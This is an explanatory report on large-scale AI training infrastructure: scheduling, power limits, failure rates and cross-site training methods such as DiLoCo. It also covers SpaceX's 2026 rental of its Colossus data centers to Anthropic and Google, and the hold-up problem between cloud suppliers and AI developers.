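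The heaviest traffic is inside a replica. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each piece of text passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, or experts, which sit on different chips. In every layer, chips have to send each piece of text to the right experts and collect the results, and do so again while calculating the gradients. Nvidia, which sells the racks, argues that this traffic has to stay inside a rack because small delays at each layer add up until extra chips no longer speed up the run. Replicas exchange gradients once per training step, and this exchange tolerates more delay. Meta therefore keeps each replica inside one zone or building and sends only gradients between buildings.

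A tenant training a large model needs whole racks that are close together on the network, because the same number of chips in scattered racks would be less useful. Reassigning racks to another tenant later may not be simple, because the cabling follows a fixed plan. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) gives the usual limits as about 3 metres for copper cables and about 50 metres for the optical cables to the first layer of switches. One reference design for 8,192 chips needs 256 switches in that first layer and 36 more above it.

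### Fragments and pre-emption

Even when enough chips are free, a job may not fit on them. *COMPASS-ABS* (Zhou and Wu, 2026) gives the example of three servers with 3, 5 and 2 free chips, 10 in all. A job with two parts, each needing 4 chips within a single server, needs only 8 chips but can't start because only one server has at least 4 free. The scheduler (the software that assigns chips to jobs) can't start one part first, since both parts have to run at the same time. Engineers call this all-or-nothing rule gang scheduling.

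Big jobs are affected most because they need completely empty servers. In a cluster of 100 servers with 8 chips each, small jobs might be spread over 90 servers when they would fit on 70 if packed tightly. A job that needs 20 empty servers then has to wait, even though at least 240 chips are free.

Some of the waste is unavoidable. For example, a job whose parts each need 5 chips leaves 3 unused in each 8-chip server, and only smaller jobs can fill them. The rest comes from poor placement, or from jobs that finish at different times and leave gaps. *Reducing Fragmentation and Starvation in GPU Clusters through Dynamic Multi-Objective Scheduling* (2025) lists two common remedies: packing small tasks onto chips that are partly in use, and moving running jobs together to free whole servers. Zhou and Wu's scheduler fills the gaps mainly with one-chip jobs, which are easy to place and made up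 64% of the tasks in one of the two sets of cluster records they examined. They prove that, if there are enough of these jobs, no more than two servers at a time are part-empty for avoidable reasons, however large the cluster is.

These schedulers deal with thousands of fairly small jobs, but a frontier developer can run into the same problem at the scale of buildings. If a site has 12 zones with 2,000 idle chips in each, it has 24,000 idle chips but no room for a replica that needs 8,192 chips in one zone. The scheduler could clear a zone, but only by interrupting the jobs in it.

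Taking chips away from a running job, called pre-emption, wastes a lot of computing time in a large synchronous run because the whole run stops, even if the supplier wants back only a few racks. Engineers periodically save the state of the model in a checkpoint. To restart, the run has to reload the latest checkpoint, reconnect all its chips and repeat any work done since that checkpoint. In Meta's measurements, a request to the company's internal cloud for a fresh set of chips took up to five minutes. Reconnecting took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips but about 200 seconds with 98,000, and the first step after a restart took several minutes instead of 20 seconds. Altogether, a restart at that scale took up to 10 minutes.

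The amount of repeated work depends on how often the run saves. Meta's system saves every 100 steps, or roughly every 33 minutes, so an unannounced pre-emption would destroy about 17 minutes of work on average. Adding the 10-minute restart gives 27 minutes on 98,000 chips, or about 44,000 chip-hours, which is five years of work for one chip. If the supplier gives notice, the developer can save first and lose only the restart time. A supplier that took some chips back every morning and returned them every night would then cause two restarts a day, which take about 20 minutes, or 1.4% of the time. That is tolerable if the run can continue on the remaining chips, as some newer systems allow, but a run that needs all its chips could not continue during the day.

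### Shared power

Chips in the same building share its power supply. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta data center with 83,000 GB200 chips. Electricity from the grid passes through about 60 main switchboards, each supplying up to around 3 MW, then through smaller switchboards to panels that feed the racks. Each device has its own limit, and the limits of the smaller devices often add up to more than the larger one above them can carry, because operators don't expect everything to draw full power at once. When a device nears its limit, software has to reduce power to the chips it feeds, which slows them down.

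Meta lowers the power limit for all the chips under the device together, because if it slowed only a few, the rest would have to wait for them. A large run spreads over many switchboards, so a shortage at one can slow the whole run. If 1% of the run's chips sit under a switchboard that has to cut their speed by 10%, the computing in every step takes about 11% longer for all the chips. The cause might be another tenant's servers on the same switchboard, or a hot afternoon, since Meta's cooling equipment draws on the same supply and in summer sometimes needs more power than planners allowed for. Tenants who want to use spare power face the same constraint, because the limit for a whole run can rise only as far as the switchboard with the least spare power allows.

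Operators also hold chips below full power on purpose. Meta chooses the limit that gives the most computing for the whole site:

total computing = number of chips the power can supply × speed of each chip at that power

A lower power limit slows each chip but leaves power for more of them. A GB200 can draw 1,200 watts, and Meta found that total computing peaked when each chip was limited to 80% of that, or 960 watts. A modest cut slows chips relatively little because they spend part of their time waiting for memory or the network, which the cut barely affects. The GB200's memory speed stays the same down to 1,000 watts but is 15% lower at 800. A tenant that rents chips by number may therefore get less speed from each one than the manufacturer's specifications suggest.

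### How often large runs break

In 2024 Meta published what was then the most detailed account of a large training run, for Llama 3. The run used 16,384 H100 chips for 54 days and had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. Hardware caused 78% of them. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that automatic recovery still kept the run productive for more than 90% of the time.

Reliability has improved since. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers in a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 chips. Llama 3 had about 3.8, counting eight chips to a server. The newer job used twice as many chips, so it was still interrupted about every 2.6 hours, but it was productive 95 to 97% of the time. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports 97% productive time over a three-month job on 9,600 chips.

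The most common causes of interruptions in Meta's newer job were faults in the chips' memory (23%) and in devices plugged into a server's internal data links, such as storage drives and the AI chips themselves (18%). Errors that corrupted the calculation without stopping it caused fewer interruptions (5.5%) but were much harder to trace. These 37 interruptions came from seven servers, and finding the cause took from several hours to several days.

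The effect of failures is less clear at 100,000 chips. Meta's engineers estimate a failure every 18 minutes. If each restart took 10 minutes, only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44%, would be productive. But Meta's own 32,000-chip job suggests a much lower failure rate. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* also uses a lower rate, assuming that an H100 fails once in about 50,000 hours.

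| Source of the failure rate | Time between failures at 100,000 chips | Productive time with a 10-minute restart |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's estimate for 100,000 chips | 18 minutes | 44% |
| Epoch AI's rate for one chip | 30 minutes | 67% |
| Meta's 32,000-chip job, scaled up | 50 minutes | 80% |

All three percentages are too high because they leave out the work the run must repeat after each failure. Meta's larger cluster may fail more often per chip, since it needs more network equipment and connects several buildings. Even so, the argument that ordinary synchronous training becomes unworkable at 100,000 chips depends heavily on the 18-minute figure.

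Meta's solution is to let the other replicas continue when one fails. In the 98,000-chip test, engineers shut down one of the 12 replicas, and the remaining 11 kept training while it recovered. Meta estimates that 80% of the time would be productive with this method if each failure stopped the whole run for three minutes. In the test, the stoppages totaled nearly five minutes, which would lower that estimate to about 72%. A software bug and a routine that smooths sudden changes in power use caused a minute and a half of that. Meta says it has solutions for both, but it had not yet repeated the test. It also checked that the method doesn't harm the finished model, though only with 256 chips and a much smaller model.

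Another way to protect against hardware failures is to keep spare chips. At Prometheus, the 1 GW cluster that Meta is building in Ohio, 8 of every 72 chips in a rack-sized group are spares, according to Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus*, a report in German. That leaves 11% of the chips idle until something breaks.

### Training across buildings and regions

A single site can rarely get as much electricity as a developer wants, so companies are looking for ways to train one model at several. Mehboob, Zink and colleagues (2026), in *PowerScale*, give the time to send an update between two sites as

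communication time = 2 × distance ÷ signal speed + size of the update ÷ bandwidth

When several sites train a model together, they all have to wait for the slowest one. Suppose two sites 1,000 km apart are training a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so a round trip between the sites takes 10 milliseconds. Sending the 2-terabyte update over a connection of 5 gigabits a second would take 53 minutes, while a training step takes 20 seconds. Bandwidth therefore matters far more than distance for exchanging gradients. Delay matters more when a single replica of the model is split between the sites. A mixture-of-experts model with 60 layers needs about 240 exchanges, one after another, for each pass through the model. At 5 milliseconds each way, these add 1.2 seconds of delay per pass, and a step may include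 several passes.

Developers can buy more bandwidth. Sending the whole 2-terabyte update in 20 seconds takes 800 gigabits a second, which is within reach of a dedicated network. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes a dedicated network that joins tens of thousands of chips across several buildings in one region. Hardwareluxx reports that some of the buildings are more than 100 km apart and that Meta used the finished first stage to train its Muse Wonder models. Prometheus is therefore a production cluster, but this doesn't show that a single training run used the most distant buildings.

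Microsoft has connected sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, and Alistair Speirs, one of its general managers, described "a network of sites supporting that one job" in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. Microsoft's more technical *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that training now consists of several kinds of work, such as initial training, later fine-tuning and producing artificial training data, and that the network lets Microsoft assign these to different sites. So "one job" may mean several jobs that serve one model, which are much easier to spread across sites than one synchronous run. Mehboob and colleagues write that both Microsoft and Google train single models across sites. Google also introduced a network design called Virgo in 2026 to make a whole campus work as one system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*.

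### Exchanging updates less often

The alternative is to send less data. In DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), a method from Google DeepMind, each site or group of chips trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps without contacting the others. The DeepMind team calls these groups learners. At the end of the period, the system calculates

combined change = average over all learners of (parameters at the last exchange − parameters now)

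and uses it to update a common model, from which every learner continues. Exchanging every 24 steps cuts the total traffic by a factor of 24. A later version sends a different twenty-fourth of the model at each step, so that the traffic doesn't come all at once. For the trillion-parameter model above, the connection would then need about 33 gigabits a second instead of 800. The price is that the copies drift apart between exchanges, which could make the finished model worse.

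These versions still made every learner wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a version that removes this wait. A central program, running on ordinary processors, collects updates from whichever learners are ready and allows a short grace period for the others. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more data. If a learner fails, the others continue training.

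The DeepMind team tested this by training a small model on two generations of Google's TPUs. The slowest learners were 18% behind the fastest, and the team added another 10% of random variation. The system did useful work 84% of the time when it waited for every learner and 100% of the time when it didn't. The finished models scored about the same (55.3 against 54.4 on text tests, and 37.0 against 37.6 on image tests). Without the grace period, the image score fell to 25.7.

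A second experiment tested whether a training run can temporarily use spare chips. The team added chips at distant locations for part of a run and compared the total training time with that of a run without them.

| Extra chips while available | Ordinary synchronous training | Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.07 times as long | 0.90 |
| 50% | 1.09 | 0.83 |
| 100% | 1.02 | 0.75 |
| 300% | 0.80 | 0.62 |

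Ordinary training got slower with up to twice as many chips, because copying the model to the new chips and exchanging gradients over long distances took more time than the extra computing saved. It got faster only with four times as many chips. With DiLoCo, even a few borrowed chips helped.

In the team's simulation of chip failures, Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners and 1.2 million chips did useful work 88% of the time, and a synchronous system that can continue with fewer chips did so 58% of the time. Douillard's summary for a wider audience, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026), compares the 88% with 27%, the result for an older kind of system that can't continue with fewer chips. The simulation assumed that each chip fails once a year, nearly six times as often as Epoch AI estimates. At 150,000 chips, which is closer to the size of current clusters, the gap was smaller, at 98% against 88%, and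 a more realistic failure rate would narrow it further.

Douillard also reports a real run across four regions of the United States, which trained a 12-billion-parameter model over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. It finished more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional synchronisation. Others have trained larger models in similar ways. 0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company that sells decentralised computing, says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025 over ordinary 1-gigabit connections. The company made this claim while disputing a record with Bittensor, a rival network on which 70 contributors had trained a 72-billion-parameter model.

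PowerScale goes further in the same direction by arranging sites in layers. Sites in one region exchange updates often over fast local links, and each region sends a combined update to the others less often and without waiting for them. In a simulation of a training run spread over 100 sites, Mehboob and colleagues found that this used up to 3.9 times less energy than having every site report to one centre. It saved energy because the sites sent less data over long distances and the chips spent less time idle, when they still draw 25 to 35% of full power. Training took about as long with either method.

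All of these tests are far smaller than frontier runs. The DeepMind team used thousands of real chips to simulate more than a million. Its largest comparison of model quality used a model with 5 billion parameters and a trillion tokens (pieces of text). At the usual six operations per parameter per token, that is about 3 × 10²² operations, or one ten-thousandth of a 90-day run on 100,000 H100s. Meta's test used 98,000 chips, and each replica held a model with several trillion parameters, but SpaceX's Colossus 2 now has 550,000 chips on one site, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*. The DeepMind team found that DiLoCo's results compare better with those of ordinary training as models grow, which is a good sign, but the largest model in that comparison had 9 billion parameters.

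## What happened when SpaceX rented its Colossus data centers to its rivals?

In May and June 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent hundreds of thousands of AI chips to Anthropic and Google, whose models compete with its own chatbot, Grok. The chips are in the Memphis-area Colossus data centers, which SpaceX acquired with xAI in February 2026. xAI brought the first of these, Colossus 1, online in 122 days in 2024 by converting an existing factory, according to *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

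The prices and dates in this case are unusually reliable because SpaceX and Anthropic both sold shares to the public later that year and had to describe their dealings to regulators. Accounts of why SpaceX rented out the data centers, and of the effects inside the company, come mostly from unnamed people and Musk's own posts.

### The agreements

SpaceX and Anthropic signed their deal on 3 May, according to *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter that analyzes company filings. Less than three months earlier, Musk had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil" (IBTimes UK, *'Misanthropic and Evil'*). Anthropic announced on 6 May that it would use all of Colossus 1, giving it more than 300 MW of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia chips within the month. It gave no price.

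SpaceX disclosed the price on 20 May, when it made its prospectus public. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June. Bloomberg reported the total in *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By then the deal also covered part of Colossus 2, the newer site. Anthropic's Tom Brown had announced this in a post that Verdict cites. SpaceX's final prospectus, dated 12 June, listed about 325,000 chips across the two sites, so roughly 105,000 were presumably at Colossus 2.

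On 5 June, Google agreed to rent about 110,000 of SpaceX's Nvidia chips from October 2026 to June 2029. Google owns more computing power than any other company, but it described the rented chips as bridge capacity to meet surging demand for Gemini Enterprise, its AI product for businesses, according to The Next Web.

Reports differ on what Google pays. SpaceX's filing sets the fee at $920 million a month, as Reuters' *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (2026) reported the same day. In November The New York Times put it at about $800 million. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* compares the two figures and calls the reason for the gap unclear. The filing is the better evidence for the contract price, but a term in the contract may explain the gap. If SpaceX missed a delivery deadline of 30 September, Google could accept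 fewer chips at a proportionately lower fee, and $800 million would correspond to about 96,000 chips.

Google's contract price works out at about $8,400 a month for each chip, compared with about $3,800 under Anthropic's original terms. Martin Alderson, a technology blogger, suspects that Google pays more because its chips are newer (Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*). Wccftech likewise reports that Google's chips are mainly at Colossus 2, and that a third tenant there, the AI company Reflection, pays $150 million a month from July 2026.

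Anthropic and SpaceX kept amending their agreements until October. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it would spend up to $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029. The monthly fee would reach about $3.1 billion, two and a half times the June rate, once SpaceX had delivered everything, which Anthropic expected in December.

In the third quarter, a client listed as Customer B in SpaceX's accounts supplied 34.5% of the company's $14.6 billion revenue, or about $1.7 billion a month. That falls between the June and December rates, as expected while capacity is still arriving. Bloomberg, citing a person familiar with the matter, identified the client as Anthropic, and Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, judges the identification sound but not certain. If it is right, SpaceX received about half of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on computing that quarter.

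### How the exit terms changed

| Contract terms, as published | Full monthly fee | Earliest date for giving notice | Earliest end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, SpaceX's prospectus of 20 May | $1.25 billion | No restriction mentioned | 90 days after notice |
| Anthropic, SpaceX's final prospectus of 12 June | $1.25 billion | About August 2026 | Early November 2026 |
| Anthropic, its own prospectus of 26 October | About $3.1 billion | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other | Early April and late May 2027 |
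| Google, SpaceX's filing of 5 June | $920 million | After 31 December 2026 | About the end of March 2027 |

On 28 May Musk described the Anthropic deal on X as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice on either side. This is compatible with a contract through May 2029. Neither side had a right to leave for the first three months, and leaving after that took 90 days' notice, so the deal had to last at least about 180 days. Musk wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term because it might need the chips back "if compute gets super tight". In a later post, which Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* quotes, he said SpaceX might renew the deal at a lower, equal or higher price, or let it end.

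The agreements' short term also helped SpaceX with its regulator. On 29 May, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission asked whether SpaceX had considered filing the agreements in full, which a company generally has to do if its business depends substantially on a contract. SpaceX answered that it could easily find other customers for the chips or use them itself, and that a right to leave on 90 days' notice was inconsistent with such dependence. Four months later, one customer was supplying over a third of SpaceX's revenue, and SpaceX still had not published the contracts.

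By October neither side could give notice before January 2027. The longer lock-in made SpaceX's income and Anthropic's capacity more certain. It also meant that for several months SpaceX gave up the right to reclaim chips that Musk had said he wanted.

Even so, Anthropic could avoid paying most of the $120.5 billion. If it gave notice on both agreements at the first opportunity, it would pay at most $18.6 billion from December 2026 to the end of May 2027. The final end date is also unclear. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that payments would reach the ceiling only in the second half of 2029, so either the terms now run past May 2029 or the ceiling includes money that Anthropic may never spend.

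### Why SpaceX rented out the chips

Musk wrote that he was willing to lease Colossus 1 because SpaceX "had already moved training to Colossus 2" (Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*). SpaceX's prospectus partly supports this, since it lists Colossus 2 as the training site for Grok 5. The New York Times reported that Colossus used less than half of its computing capacity during 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*, but no filing confirms that figure.

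The main account of why SpaceX had moved its training is a Bloomberg report, *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It* (Ludlow, 2026), which relies on anonymous sources. They said SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced models on three campuses joined into one cluster. Engineers ran into delays on the links between Colossus 1 and the other two sites, more than 10 miles away, and the ageing network made the problem worse. Colossus 1 also mixes several generations of chip, so the faster chips had to wait for the slower ones. SpaceX did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

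Other outlets turned this into a stronger claim. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, wrote that SpaceX could not make the facility work for its own models. She relied on Ludlow's report, so her article does not independently confirm it. Her claim is also too broad, because SpaceX had used the Colossus facilities to train earlier Grok models. In September 2025, Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) described Colossus 1 as the world's largest fully operational cluster working as one system, excluding Google's. Ludlow's sources describe trouble joining Colossus 1 to other sites.

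Old equipment with too little bandwidth is a more plausible obstacle than distance. Distance alone can't explain the problem, because light in optical fibre covers ten miles in less than a tenth of a millisecond, and Meta runs a network joining buildings that are much farther apart. SpaceX could have replaced the equipment, but that would have taken money and time, and Anthropic was willing to pay for the site as it was.

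#### The 11% figure

The most repeated number in this story, that xAI used only 11% of its computing power, comes from The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once*, whose reporter spoke to one person who had seen an internal memo. Business Insider had reported on the memo earlier. A researcher at a rival company told The Information that 11% was "appallingly low", but also that most of xAI's competitors find it hard to get past 40%. The headline of Mujtaba's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* gives 43 to 46% for Meta and Google.

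The 11% figure measures utilisation across xAI's whole fleet of about 500,000 chips. Commentators have often misread it. Advisor Perspectives' *Forget Grok. Musk's AI Edge Is Infrastructure, Not Software* (2026) applied it to Colossus 1 and attributed it to weak demand for the chatbot. But a cluster can be busy day and night and still have low utilisation if its chips spend most of their time waiting for data.

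Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* blames the mixture of chips instead, following analysts at Mirae Asset Securities, a South Korean investment bank. The analysts count roughly 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s at Colossus 1. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, and a GB200 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so the site's peak is equal to about 250,000 H100s. If every GB200 slowed to the pace of an H100, the site would still deliver the equivalent of 220,000, or 88% of its peak. A job that would otherwise reach 40% utilisation would reach about 35%. Mixed chips therefore can't explain a figure of 11%, even at Colossus 1, and the memo covered the rest of the fleet as well.

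Most of the shortfall must have other causes. The Information mentions that research stops and starts, leaving chips idle while people study the results and decide what to try next. Software is another likely cause. Musk later said that his engineers had spent six to eight months rewriting the programs for training and running models from scratch, which suggests that the old ones did not work well.

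#### Demand for Grok and the share sale

Demand for Grok was falling before the deal. Monthly downloads of the app fell from over 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, according to Bug's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1*, a report in Croatian, but a controversy over sexualised images had pushed January's downloads up. Daily users, who matter more for the number of chips in use, fell 12%, from 13.9 million to 12.2 million. A decline of that size would free some chips, but nowhere near 220,000 unless Grok had been using far fewer than SpaceX had planned for, which Alderson thinks is likely.

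SpaceX filed its prospectus two weeks after Anthropic's announcement, and its shares began trading in June. Its AI business, which includes the social network X, had lost $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. A tenant paying $15 billion a year changed how that business looked to investors. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) named this as one of two things the deal did for Musk. The other was to annoy Sam Altman of OpenAI, with whom Musk was in a legal dispute. Nobody has published a document showing that the share sale was the motive for the deal.

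Mirae's analysts estimated that renting out Colossus 1 would earn $5–6 billion a year and bring xAI roughly to break-even, and they presented Colossus 2 as the better site for training. Mirae had an interest in the deal, since the cover of SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Mirae Asset Securities among the banks selling the shares. Google, the second large tenant, is a major shareholder in SpaceX, as Alderson points out, and so gained from a higher valuation.

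The reported faults of Colossus 1 help to explain why SpaceX gave up that site first, but not why it went on to rent out chips at Colossus 2, where the equipment is newer and more uniform. The price SpaceX could charge is a simpler explanation. Its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, said in October that new installations were paying for themselves in less than a year. Alderson estimated that the original deals would take about 18 months to recover a building cost of roughly $40 billion, before running costs. Either would be a quick return for a data center.

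SpaceX told investors that the first two clusters at Colossus 2 came online at about a quarter of the usual cost, but its construction methods may raise its costs later. The Information's *xAI's Fast, Cheap Data Center Build-Out Has Hidden Costs* reports that the temporary power and cooling equipment that sped up construction has had reliability problems.

### What Anthropic did with the capacity

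Anthropic was short of capacity in early 2026, after planning for tenfold growth and getting something closer to eightyfold. On the day it announced the deal it relaxed three limits:

- It doubled the amount that subscribers to its Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise plans could use Claude Code, its programming tool, in any five-hour period.
- It ended the lower Claude Code limits that had applied to Pro and Max subscribers at busy times of day.
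- It considerably raised the limits for developers who connect their own software to its Opus models.

The second change reversed a recent restriction that counted usage between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time more heavily against a subscriber's allowance, because Americans and Europeans are both at work in those hours. Alderson found in June that the peak-time shortage had eased, though he still thought the service unreliable.

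SpaceX's chips were not the only reason for these changes. Anthropic credited the deal "along with our other recent compute deals", and it lifted the limits immediately, though the chips were due to arrive over the following month. It may have been running its existing chips closer to full capacity because more were coming. Still, the SpaceX deal offered 300 MW within a month, which was much faster relief than Anthropic's deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom offered.

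Anthropic said that the Colossus 1 chips would directly improve capacity for Pro and Max subscribers, which means inference. Inference suits a site with mixed chips and an old network because answering a user takes only a small group of chips. This use also supports the idea that Colossus 1 was worth more to Anthropic than to SpaceX. It is less clear what Anthropic does with its share of Colossus 2. Those chips would suit training, and neither company has published anything that rules it out.

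### Whether the rental delayed Grok 5

At the end of 2025 Musk planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026. According to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), it was still not out on 7 December, and several versions of its predecessor, Grok 4.8, were still in testing. On 10 November Musk conceded that Grok 4.8 was not as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. He thought Grok 5 should be able to beat Opus 5.5, perhaps in two or three months, which would make it at least nine months late.

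The rental can't have caused the start of this delay, because the first quarter ended a month before SpaceX and Anthropic signed. SpaceX had other troubles then. More than 50 researchers and engineers left after it absorbed xAI in February, including some from the team that built the systems for training new frontier models, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Musk defends AI ambitions as IPO reveals trouble* (2026). In March Musk said he was rebuilding the company "from the foundations up". The software rewrite also took months. The plans grew too. Musk said in April that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and another with 10 trillion. He had announced Grok 5 as a 6-trillion-parameter model, twice the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4, but did not say which of the two models would be Grok 5.

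Whether the rental then made the delay longer depends on how many chips SpaceX kept and how well it used them. If it had 500,000 chips and rented 325,000 to Anthropic, it kept 175,000. At 11% utilisation, the whole fleet did as much work as 55,000 chips running at full speed. At 40%, the remaining 175,000 would do as much as 70,000. SpaceX could therefore have rented out about two thirds of its chips and still had more useful computing power than before, if it had raised utilisation of the rest to its rivals' level. It has not published a newer utilisation figure, so outsiders cannot tell whether it did. The calculation also leaves out chips that SpaceX has installed since.

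SpaceX has also rented out more capacity since then. If Anthropic pays the same price per chip as Google for the chips it added after June, the extra $1.85 billion a month rents about 220,000 of them. Together with the chips in the original Anthropic contract and in Google's and Reflection's contracts, that makes about 450,000 newer chips, which need roughly 950 MW at 2.1 kilowatts each. Adding Colossus 1 brings the total to about 1.25 GW, between two fifths and half of the 2.5 to 3 GW that SpaceX expected to have by the end of the year. This rough estimate depends on the assumed price, but it suggests that a large part of the newest equipment is now rented to other companies.

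SpaceX's own decisions are the best evidence that a lack of chips didn't delay Grok 5. Under the June terms, it could have given Anthropic notice from August and had the capacity back by November. Instead, it extended the lock-in to 2027 and rented out more capacity. Either SpaceX had enough chips for Grok 5, or it preferred the rent to an earlier release. If it preferred the rent, the rental partly caused the delay, and the public evidence can't rule that out.

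### What changed for SpaceX's engineers

The rental brought in a lot of money. SpaceX's AI division had revenue of about $7.56 billion in the third quarter, more than nine times as much as a year earlier, Business Today reports. If Customer B is Anthropic, it supplied two thirds of the division's revenue that quarter. SpaceX needed the income because it had spent nearly $16 billion on AI infrastructure in the second quarter alone (Fortune).

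The rental seems to have changed how Musk judged the use of chips inside the company. The New York Times reported on 23 November that he had renamed a chat group of several hundred engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete". IBTimes UK dates the renaming to August, though some accounts imply it happened in November. Musk also told engineers to justify their use of chips and warned that they could lose their jobs for wasting them. He said that revenue per chip mattered more than scores on tests of model ability. In November, Mike Nicolls, the president of the AI division, told staff that they were falling behind Anthropic.

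That month Nicolls also announced he was breaking up the 60-person team behind Grok Imagine, which generates images and video. Some team members lost their jobs, though SpaceX has not necessarily ended the product. In September the company had dropped its AI companions and moved engineers from another project, Digital Optimus, to work on Grok's core abilities.

None of these reports shows that SpaceX closed the Imagine team to free chips for tenants. SpaceX seems more likely to have moved the engineers to Grok's core abilities to catch up on the main model, which a company in its position might have done without any tenants. But once SpaceX could rent out its chips, every project had a cost in lost rent. Before May 2026, a chip that a SpaceX team used badly would probably have sat idle otherwise. At Google's rate, a team that uses 10,000 of the newer chips costs the company about $84 million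 a month in rent it could have collected.

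## What happens when a cloud partner also competes with its customer?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to OpenAI or Anthropic while owning shares in them, selling their models to businesses and building AI products that compete with theirs. The supplier could use the same chips for its own products, as SpaceX could at Colossus. A contract sets how much capacity the developer gets and what it pays, but it can't cover every decision the supplier will face over ten years. Economists have studied how companies treat each other when contracts leave such decisions open since the 1970s.

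### The hold-up problem

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the classic example, a printing press. A publisher rents the press for $5,500 a day, which just covers the owner's daily costs of $1,500 to run it and $4,000 for the purchase price spread over its life. Once the press is installed, the next best customer at that location would pay only $3,500. The publisher can claim that business is bad and cut the rent to a little over $3,500, and the owner will accept because every alternative is worse. The publisher then gains almost $2,000 a day that the owner was counting on when it bought the press.

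The owner can also exploit the publisher. A newspaper with no other press nearby can't skip tomorrow's edition, so the owner can claim breakdowns or high maintenance costs and ask for more money. Economists call this the hold-up problem. It can arise even if many press owners competed for the job at the start, because the dependence comes afterwards, when one side has invested in something that is worth much less with any other partner. A clear contract may not prevent it, because a newspaper can't wait for a court to rule.

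Oliver Hart won a Nobel prize partly for explaining why ownership matters here. His Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017), describes a power plant next to a coal mine. The two sign a long contract for the quantity, quality and price of coal. Ten years later, the ash content turns out to matter, and the contract doesn't cover it. The mine may be entitled to supply high-ash coal, which is cheaper to dig, and the plant has to pay extra for anything better. Whoever owns the mine decides what the contract left open. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986), the paper behind this theory, calls the right to make such decisions residual rights and treats buying an asset as buying those rights.

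In a cloud deal, the cloud company owns the chips and so has the residual rights, meaning it decides whatever the contract doesn't specify. Few of these contracts are public, but they might leave open which customer gets the first racks of a new chip, how close together a tenant's racks are, whose servers the staff repair first, and who slows down when power runs short. Meanwhile, the developer has tied itself to the supplier by tuning its software to the supplier's chips and network, storing its data there, and signing up customers through the supplier's sales channels.

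A rough estimate of what the developer would put up with in one year, rather than leave, is

(price of similar capacity elsewhere − contract price) + cost of moving

Suppose a developer pays its cloud partner $10 billion a year, could rent similar chips elsewhere for $11 billion, and would lose $3 billion to software rewrites and months of delay if it moved. It should tolerate up to $4 billion worth of extra charges or poor service before leaving. A shortage raises that figure by making chips elsewhere more expensive. *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, cites the research firm SemiAnalysis as saying that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 60% in a year. If the capacity elsewhere costs $16 billion, the developer should tolerate up to $9 billion, and if nobody else has chips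 to rent, it can't leave.

A supplier with no AI products would use this position to charge more. A supplier that competes with the developer might prefer to keep the chips for itself, and it also gains if the developer's products get worse, so an offer of more money may not be enough. The prospect of future business is its main restraint. Klein and his colleagues call this an implicit contract, in which a supplier that cheats a customer loses that customer's later orders. The threat is weak in a shortage, when other customers are waiting, and stronger when the developer is one of the supplier's largest accounts.

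### Defences and their costs

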